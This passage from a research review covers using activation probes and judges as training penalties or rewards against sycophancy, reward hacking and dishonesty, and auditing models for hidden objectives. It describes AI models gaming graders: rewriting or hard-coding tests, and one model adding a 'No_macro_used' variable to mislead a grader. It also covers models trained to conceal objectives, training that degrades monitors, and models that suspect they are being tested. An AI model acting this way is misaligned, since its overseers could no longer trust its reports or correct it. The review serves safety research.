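Medical sycophancy fell by 22.4 points, to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward, while performance dropped by only 1.2 points. Yet the probe was poor at detecting sycophancy in medical answers, with an AUROC of 0.65. At the new threshold, it caught 75% of sycophantic answers but also flagged 48% of non-sycophantic ones.

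Such a filter can still improve the training data. If 40 of 100 answers are sycophantic, it removes 30 of them and about 29 of the other 60, which lowers the sycophantic share of what remains from 40% to about 24%. However, this discards more than half of the data. The easier questions also contributed to the fall, so the probe doesn't account for all of it. The researchers chose the threshold using labelled medical answers, which a developer facing an unknown failure would not have.

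In the biography environment, training without a monitor raised the score for detail from 0.30 to 0.96 and cut the share of supported claims from 23% to 11%. The probe caught 68% of hacks in earlier tests but only about 30% of those that arose as hacking became established during training. The judge, which read only the text, almost eliminated the problem. For hallucinated biographies, reading activations had no practical advantage over having a capable judge read the output.

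### Discounting rewards by a shortcut score

A probe can also reduce rewards by degrees. In April 2026, Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, tested this on a similar coding loophole, using their shortcut direction. They standardise each answer's shortcut score within its GRPO group to give z, then change the reward r of any answer with an above-average score:

r′ = r × (1 − α·sigmoid(z)), if z > 0

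The method is called Advantage Modification because the new reward changes the advantage. With α = 2, Phi-4-mini's hacking rate was 24.9%, compared with 99.9% without the method. For Llama-3.2-3B, it was 15.1% instead of 78.9%. Coding accuracy without access to the tests rose from 1.2% to 12.0% in Phi and from 1.9% to 5.1% in Llama. When there was no loophole in training, the method barely affected accuracy.

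At α = 2, the formula turns a positive reward negative whenever z is positive, because the sigmoid of z is then above 0.5 and the multiplier is below zero. A successful hack with a reward of 3.5 and z = 1 ends up with about −1.6, well below the 0.5 that an honest failure gets for compiling. At α = 1, the same hack keeps about 0.9, which is still more than the honest failure gets. This may be why Phi's hacking rate was 84.0% at α = 1. A version that subtracted 2z from the reward leaves this hack with 1.5, and it reduced Phi's rate only to 64.8%.

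Wu and Tang write that they take the score from the last token of the prompt, but it probably came from the answers. All answers in a GRPO group share a prompt, so scores taken from the prompt would be identical, z would be zero and the method would do nothing. They also didn't need activations to find these hacks, because rewriting the test function is visible in the code. They did not compare their method with a penalty based on a simple check of the code.

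### Drift without any misbehaviour

A probe can become less reliable during training even if the model never hacks. In one of Wong and colleagues' coding runs, the probe's threshold was so low that it initially flagged about 60% of answers, none of which were hacks. By step 400, the penalty had reduced the flags almost to zero, which looked like an improvement.

The researchers then ran a stored set of hacks from other runs through the model. The probe caught 48% of them, down from 89% before training. This change had not been visible in the model's answers. Training had lowered the probe's scores for answers without hacks, and it seems to have lowered the scores for hacks as well.

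Estimates of drift vary widely. Wu and Tang found that their directions hardly moved during reinforcement learning, but they did not repeat the check on models trained with the shortcut discount. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites Nabi (2026), who found that GRPO rotated a correctness probe's direction, though a refitted probe stayed accurate. It also cites work in which a frozen probe stayed largely reliable when its score influenced training, as long as no gradient passed through the probe. Wong and colleagues' penalties also passed no gradient through the probe, but they caused substantial drift. Keeping gradients out of the probe may therefore reduce drift, but it doesn't guarantee a stable probe.

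A researcher can easily repair some drift by running the old and new models on the same texts and fitting an affine map, h_old ≈ A·h_new + c, that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* found that such a map, fitted without any labels, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases tested. In a separate failure, even newly trained probes lost accuracy, which suggests that the model no longer represented the information, and a map cannot restore information that is gone.

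### Refitting the probe as the model changes

The ETH Zurich study dealt with drift by updating the probe throughout training. The probe entered as a loss term. At each step the model wrote answers, and the probe gave each token a raw score z, positive for text it classed as dishonest or harmful. With a single probe, the loss was:

loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β·KL

A token with z = 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, and one with z = −1 or lower adds nothing. The KL term measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's on ordinary requests, and β sets its weight. Training used no judge and gave the model no example answers to imitate, so the probe was the only signal for better behaviour.

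The researchers compared frozen and refitted probes on harmful requests, using two models without safeguards, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. When the probe was frozen, its part of the loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Refitting the probe after every training step, on fresh activations from the same labelled texts, substantially reduced harmfulness. During training, the probe's direction turned by up to about 90° from where it started.

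Lower harmfulness did not always mean good answers. The selected models explicitly refused at most 1% of the harmful requests, and many of their replies were garbled, particularly those from the 7-billion-parameter model. A probe loss penalises one property and does not specify what the model should write instead.

The honesty results were more encouraging. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B against refitted dishonesty probes and tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. The model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with a set of non-linear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear ones. General ability did not decline, and the answers stayed coherent. In one example, a user insisted that T. rex never existed and asked for an article to prove it. The original model wrote the article,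 while the trained model disputed the claim. This is close to resisting sycophancy, although the study did not measure sycophancy separately.

These gains are probably somewhat inflated. The researchers chose the checkpoint with the highest MASK honesty among those that kept at least 95% of the original ability, and reported its score on the same prompts. With 100 prompts, the difference between 0.70 and 0.75 could also be due to chance.

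After training, new linear probes could still detect dishonesty almost as well as before. Their AUROCs were 0.98 to 0.99 on held-out examples from the same dataset they were fitted on, compared with 0.99 for the original model. On MASK, the benchmark that measured the improvement, the signal was weak both before training (0.73) and after it (0.69 to 0.72).

Harmfulness also stayed decodable after training against a frozen probe, and that training barely improved behaviour. Developers can therefore still build a new monitor if they have labelled examples, but decodability is not evidence that the training worked. Decodability may also depend on the type of probe. *Honesty Is a Race* cites Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who refitted probes after reinforcement learning on code. A probe trained on the coding task still separated hacked from honest code, while general deception probes did much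 worse.

### Correctness probes as rewards

A correctness probe could provide a reward where no program can check the answer. *Right Makes Might* (2026) cites a study by Guo and colleagues in which a linear probe predicted rewards nearly as well as a full reward model. But *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford, found that predicting a reward is easier than replacing it.

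Researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. After ordinary reinforcement learning with an exact checker, a probe at the end of the model's reasoning had an AUROC of 0.98. Choosing whichever of 16 answers had the highest probe score raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the researchers used the same probe as the reward for further training, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points. It fell by 22 points when they started from a model without the earlier reinforcement learning.

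Using a probe to choose among 16 answers can exploit only the errors the probe makes on those answers. Training with the probe, however, changes which answers the model produces, so they can become steadily less like the examples on which the probe was accurate.

One safer design multiplies the two scores:

reward = checker's score × probe's score

The checker gives 1 for a correct answer and at most 0.1 for a wrong one, whatever the probe score. This prevented the collapse, but the 2.8-point gain in accuracy over ordinary training was not statistically significant. Another design uses the probe only to estimate how well the model usually does on a puzzle, and subtracts that estimate from the checker's reward to reduce noise. Yeung and Ramaswamy support this second design with a theoretical argument, not an experiment. Both designs need a checker, so they are of little use for the open-ended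 tasks where a probe would be most valuable.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probe readings as rewards to reduce and correct hallucinations. Wong and colleagues point out that many studies of this kind run the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The trained model can then affect the score only through the text it writes, so changes in its own activations cannot distort the probe's readings. But the probe is then in effect a text classifier, and it cannot detect anything that appears only in the trained model's activations.

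### Correcting the reward model

If the reward model favours sycophantic or overconfident answers, developers could correct it before training the language model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried this on five reward models in March 2026. For each bias, they computed a difference-of-means direction p from matched answers, scaled it to length 1, and removed that component from the reward model's final hidden state:

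h′ = h − (p·h)p

If the reward is a weighted sum w·h + b, the correction subtracts (p·h)(w·p) from it. Suppose w·p is 0.5, and p·h is 4 for a long answer and 1 for a short one. Length was then adding 2.0 to the long answer's reward and 0.5 to the short one's, and the correction removes both amounts.

The method reduced length bias in both directions. The oldest of the five models favoured long answers, while several newer ones, trained on data selected to avoid that bias, penalised them. When the corrected models chose the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. In three of the models, the correction also reduced position bias, a preference for answers in a particular place in a list.

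All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Training on such rewards could make a language model miscalibrated by teaching it to sound certain. After the correction, the reward models tended to score the direct version higher when they had ranked the answers correctly and the hedged version higher when they had not.

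However, removing too much of a direction can do harm. In a related test, Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model preferred, from low to high, and whether it had picked the right answer. Full correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.10 in another, where half-strength correction raised it to 0.33. In the second model, the direction seems to have carried useful information about confidence as well as the bias.

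The reward models favored a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time on questions where they had otherwise identified the right answer. Removing an agreement direction could not reduce this sycophancy without drawbacks such as weaker support for users who were right. This is likely because, as the earlier evidence on language models suggests, such a direction covers both sycophantic and genuine agreement. Fein and colleagues intervened only at the last layer with a simple linear method, and an earlier layer or a more specific direction might work better.

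They tested the corrections by ranking and selecting existing answers, not by training a language model on the corrected rewards. Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe was also useful for selection but failed as a training target, so the corrections may not work in training either.

### The dispute over training on model internals

Some researchers think developers should not use interpretability tools in training at all, because they would lose the tool they need to find out whether the training worked. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 objection: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called the practice "the most forbidden technique" in 2025.

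*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares using interpretability tools in training to natural selection. The tools catch some bad behaviours and training removes them, but further training for capability produces new ones. Over many rounds, the behaviours that survive are those the tools cannot detect. By this argument, a single successful experiment offers limited reassurance, because the danger builds up with repetition.

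The dispute intensified in early 2026, when the interpretability company Goodfire promoted the approach. Its *Intentional design* describes a plan to use interpretability tools to control what a model learns from each training example. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the study by Wong and colleagues, defended research on such methods in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Nanda is unsure whether using them on the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. Nanda sees little immediate risk because the methods would be hard to fit into the systems that now train those models.

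The experiments so far support parts of both positions. The ETH Zurich researchers present their honesty results as evidence against a blanket ban, because behaviour improved and new probes still worked. But they ran only 30 training steps on honesty, so they did not test the repeated cycle that worries critics.

Wong and colleagues found that training against one monitor can also make other monitors less accurate. In three runs that used a judge as the penalty, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Keeping a second monitor out of training therefore does not make it fully independent. These judges read text, so the result does not show how accurate a separate activation probe would remain.

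*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a compromise in which developers could train on interpretability signals if they also kept the version of the model from before that training, ran their safety evaluations on it, and made it as widely available as the new one. Evaluating the old version would not reveal problems that the later training introduced. But outside researchers could run the same text through both versions and measure how much a probe's readings had changed.

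## Audits that search activations without a labelled behaviour

Comparing a probe's readings before and after training can reveal changes only in the property the probe was trained to detect. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update without measuring sycophancy, and a developer who has not thought to measure a failure is unlikely to have labelled examples of it. An alignment audit can start without labelled examples. The auditor takes a model that may have an unwanted behaviour or aim and tries to identify it by searching the model's outputs, training data or activations.

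### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation into a short list of active features. Wilhelm and colleagues' reward-hacking monitor passed these features to a classifier trained on labelled examples. An auditor instead reads the texts that activate each feature most strongly, works out what the feature responds to, and looks for anything suspicious.

The list can include only features the autoencoder learned. A concept that rarely appears in its training text may have no feature of its own. A feature can also respond to several unrelated things, so the auditor may misinterpret it. Even a correctly interpreted feature may only reflect the topic of the text.

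### Subtracting the earlier model

An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can look at what changed. The Activation Difference Lens, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, runs both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. It averages the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions j:

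δⱼ = average over texts of (fine-tuned hⱼ − original hⱼ)

The method translates this vector into words in two ways. It inserts the vector into a prompt that gets the model to name the word closest to the vector, and it steers the fine-tuned model along the vector while the model answers unrelated questions. Neither step requires the fine-tuning data. One Qwen model had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences. The first step's top tokens for this model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when steered, the model began a joke about a barista with a "cozy cat coffee".

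Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 models fine-tuned on false facts, harmful advice, secret words or a love of cats. A GPT-5 agent that had the lens's output and could send five prompts to the models identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases and most of the specifics in 30%. An agent with fifty prompts but no lens identified the broad purpose in 39% of cases and most of the specifics in 1%.

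The average difference mostly reflects changes that occur in every text. Suppose fine-tuning adds (2, 0) to every activation and a further (0, 5) in the one text in a hundred where a user disputes an answer. The average difference is (2, 0.05), so the change specific to disputes almost disappears. The opening words of random web text rarely contain a dispute. The lens could therefore miss a model that gives in to users only under pressure.

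### Descriptions in plain language

At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained models to describe activations in words (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). A natural-language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

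Both copies first learn from summaries of text written by another model. Reinforcement learning then rewards the first copy for descriptions that let the second rebuild the activation accurately, while the second copy trains to get better at rebuilding. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation. The trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, which leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. The description could therefore omit a fault that has little effect on the activations.

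The method has helped explain faults that arose in ordinary training. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

Another case is closer to reward hacking. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used", set to true. The descriptions of its activations referred to the variable as a way to mislead a grader, though the model's written output didn't mention a grader.

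Such descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a source that wasn't in the passage. Statements about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But these checks only covered statements about the input text. Researchers can't check statements about the model's motive against the text, so the account of the misleading variable is a hypothesis.

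A toy experiment gives such hypotheses some causal support. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, used the second copy to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, and steered the model along the difference. This produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. But the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version.

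The method also becomes impractical to run on every activation in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, because it writes hundreds of tokens about each one. An auditor therefore has to choose which activations to examine.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a model with a hidden objective to test whether auditors could find it. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents about 52 fictional errors in the reward models that developers use in preference training. Two of these errors were favouring recipes that contain chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model further, rewarding it for exploiting 47 of the errors and for hiding the reason.

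The resulting model also exploited the other five errors and new ones that it encountered only in a prompt. This suggests a general tendency to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly, beyond the 47 habits it was trained on. Marks and colleagues call this reward-model sycophancy. It combines sycophancy with reward hacking, although the model is pleasing a grader, possibly at the user's expense.

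Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to the reward-model errors and list more than 90% of them. The times in the table show how long teams took to discover that the model had information about these errors.

| Team | Access | Route | Hours of work, all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Found a feature for reward-model errors | 1.5 |
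| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Catalogued odd behaviours, then found the feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | Started the model's replies for it, then searched the data | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find the objective | More than 70 |

Team 1's success is limited evidence for searching activations. One researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked at the active features, and found one for reward-model errors. That feature led to training documents that discuss unintended AI behaviour, as the researcher's sentence did. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) reports that an ordinary search of the training data for text with a similar meaning worked just as well.

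Features worked better when the auditor started from a symptom, such as the model putting chocolate in an omelette. Searching the training data for similar text finds only recipes, but some of the features active while the model writes the recipe are related to reward-model errors. Switching these features on and off showed that they contributed to the choice of chocolate.

Training data seems to have mattered more than access to activations. Team 3 could have used the model's weights but never did, and it still succeeded. It was also lucky. Its first breakthrough came from searching for a fictional name that appeared in two of the datasets, probably because the language models that wrote the text favour certain names. But it was already planning to search for "reward model", which would have led to the same documents. Team 4 had no data to search and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours.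 However, the game had only four teams, which differed in size and background, so the results aren't a reliable ranking of methods.

### The open replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B using preference training instead of reinforcement learning, and released it with its training data. The model again exploited errors that its training had not rewarded. After being trained to conceal its objective, it almost never revealed that objective under questioning. Two indirect questioning methods that had exposed the original model in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts essentially failed on the replica.

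A public sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the synthetic documents still contained a relevant feature. The feature was active where the replica added needless decimal places, recommended films or exploited other errors, and also on the documents about those errors. In the original Llama model, the same feature was active mainly on technical text, including chemistry, so its usual meaning would not have revealed the objective.

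The researchers already knew what the model was hiding when they found the feature among the twenty strongest on prompts from their own training set. They did not run another auditing game, and they acknowledge that the feature might not have helped a team without this knowledge.

### AuditBench and the advantage of better questions

An auditing game with human players is hard to repeat because the players learn the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the players with an AI agent and tested it on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The researchers planted each behaviour in some versions by training on conversations that demonstrate it, and in others by training on documents that describe it. They then trained each version to conceal its behaviour, using one of two methods.

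Several behaviours are close to the sycophancy and reward hacking that probes target. One group of models defers to users who are wrong, another flatters every user, and a third gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. A fourth group hard-codes the expected test results for impossible programming problems, and a fifth leaves exploitable flaws in reward functions it writes. None of the behaviours is a mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

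The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeds if any guess is right, which is a generous criterion because a developer auditing a real model would not know which of the ten to believe. The table gives success rates over 16 audits of each model.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
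| Continuing raw text, with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

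The three best tools did not read activations. Their advantage came from a second model that wrote many varied prompts, since the agent used the same techniques poorly when it had to write the prompts itself.

The difficulty of an audit depended heavily on how the model was trained. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, but in 22.2% on models that had learned from demonstrations and whose concealment training also penalised confessions. Tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier group. On models with the stronger concealment training, the agent was slightly less successful with these tools than with ordinary conversation.

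The agent did not always use the relevant information that tools found in the activations. For the models that hard-code test results, the sparse autoencoder found features about input and output formats in competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The gap also affected tools that read only outputs. Summaries from another auditing agent raised detection of deference to users from 17 to 41 of 64 audits, but distracted the agent from behaviours it would otherwise have found.

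Three months later, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported a better result for reading activations. They had an agent with natural-language autoencoders audit a version of the reward-model sycophant from the original game. The agent found the root cause more often than agents with the baseline tools, and it could do so without any of the model's training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read autoencoder descriptions that linked the choice to "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

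This does not overturn the *AuditBench* result, because *AuditBench* did not test natural-language autoencoders and the later experiment used a different agent and only one target model. The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model errors. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not the link between them, and an auditor who did not know the answer might have chosen that layer. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, which contained the synthetic documents, search alone worked well and the autoencoders added nothing.

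### What system cards report

An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 for the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. A judge scored the internal evidence from 1 to 10, where 6 or higher means that the evidence links an internal state to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored at least 6 for awareness of being tested, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

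Awareness of being tested can distort tests for all three failures if a model behaves better when it treats a situation as a test. The 43% figure does not measure how much behaviour changed or in which direction, and cheema criticises the card for offering little evidence on either. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) adds that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

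System cards give more direct evidence on reward exploitation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the card for Claude Opus 4.8, in which an activation monitor detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled reinforcement-learning episodes. It also reports that the model in the Fable 5 card increasingly tracked whether its environment was exploitable, which could affect its behaviour. A summary of that card by the company Digital Applied (2026) puts hidden awareness of grading at about 24% in coding environments with a high risk of exploitation and about 3% in real use. The 5% and 24% come from different models and selections of tasks, so they do not establish a trend.

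*Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, describes an analysis that compared activations in the base and post-trained models. Signs of "task cheating" increased more after post-training than signs of any other kind of misbehaviour, and the analysis traced at least some of the changes to particular training data.

The evidence on honesty and uncertainty is more behavioural. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that asked for false statements when the harm seemed low. It also declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. These results describe what the model wrote and don't show whether its activations still contained a good estimate of which answers were wrong.

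### Measuring reward-seeking through behaviour

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for a related tendency without reading activations. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on its representation of what its grader rewards. They fine-tuned two copies of the model, each on a different set of fictional documents. In one set, graders reward a compact way of writing Python loops, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other set reverses these preferences.

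grader gap = share of compact loops when graders reward them − share when graders reward ordinary loops

If the first copy uses compact loops 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean the model sided with the leadership. Across checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run without safety training, the gap generally grew as reinforcement learning continued. In a check, the average gap was 86 points for a model that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards and 33 points for the unmodified model.

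This approach measures an effect on behaviour directly, whereas a description of an activation may be wrong or irrelevant to the answer. But the auditor has to decide in advance which preferences to test. Both approaches can miss some reward hacking because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model may have learned a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without representing a grader.

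### Planted failures and null results

In *AuditBench*, the average audit success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and an audit that never raises false alarms finds nothing. The chance falls to 11% at the higher success rate and 16% at the lower one. The success rate for a fault that arose in ordinary training is unknown, so an auditor can't calculate how much a null result should lower their estimate.

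Methods that compare activations probably succeed less often than tests on planted faults suggest. Minder and colleagues found that the traces these methods detect came largely from overfitting to narrow fine-tuning data. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning documents greatly weakened the traces, and with equal numbers of each, the auditing agents no longer reliably identified even the broad subject of the fine-tuning. Sometimes the added text also weakened the planted fact itself. General chat training, which is much closer to how developers train an assistant, left little or no readable trace.

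Teams with access to the training data had a similar advantage in the auditing game, because a small set of documents described the whole problem. Ordinary post-training has no documents that explain why a model flatters its users. The cause may be a slight preference spread across many thousands of ratings.

Some planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones, because researchers trained the models to conceal them. A naturally sycophantic model may flatter users openly, and in *AuditBench* ordinary conversation was enough to find flattery reliably. The concern is greatest for faults that appear rarely or that a model does not reveal when asked.

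Natural-language autoencoders have helped researchers investigate some faults that nobody planted, including the unexpected replies in Russian. But the researchers had already seen those replies, and explaining a known fault is easier than finding an unknown one. The method can also miss a state that is plain from the text. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. Descriptions of fifty tokens sampled from each transcript revealed this suspicion less often than a grader reading the text did. Even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it.
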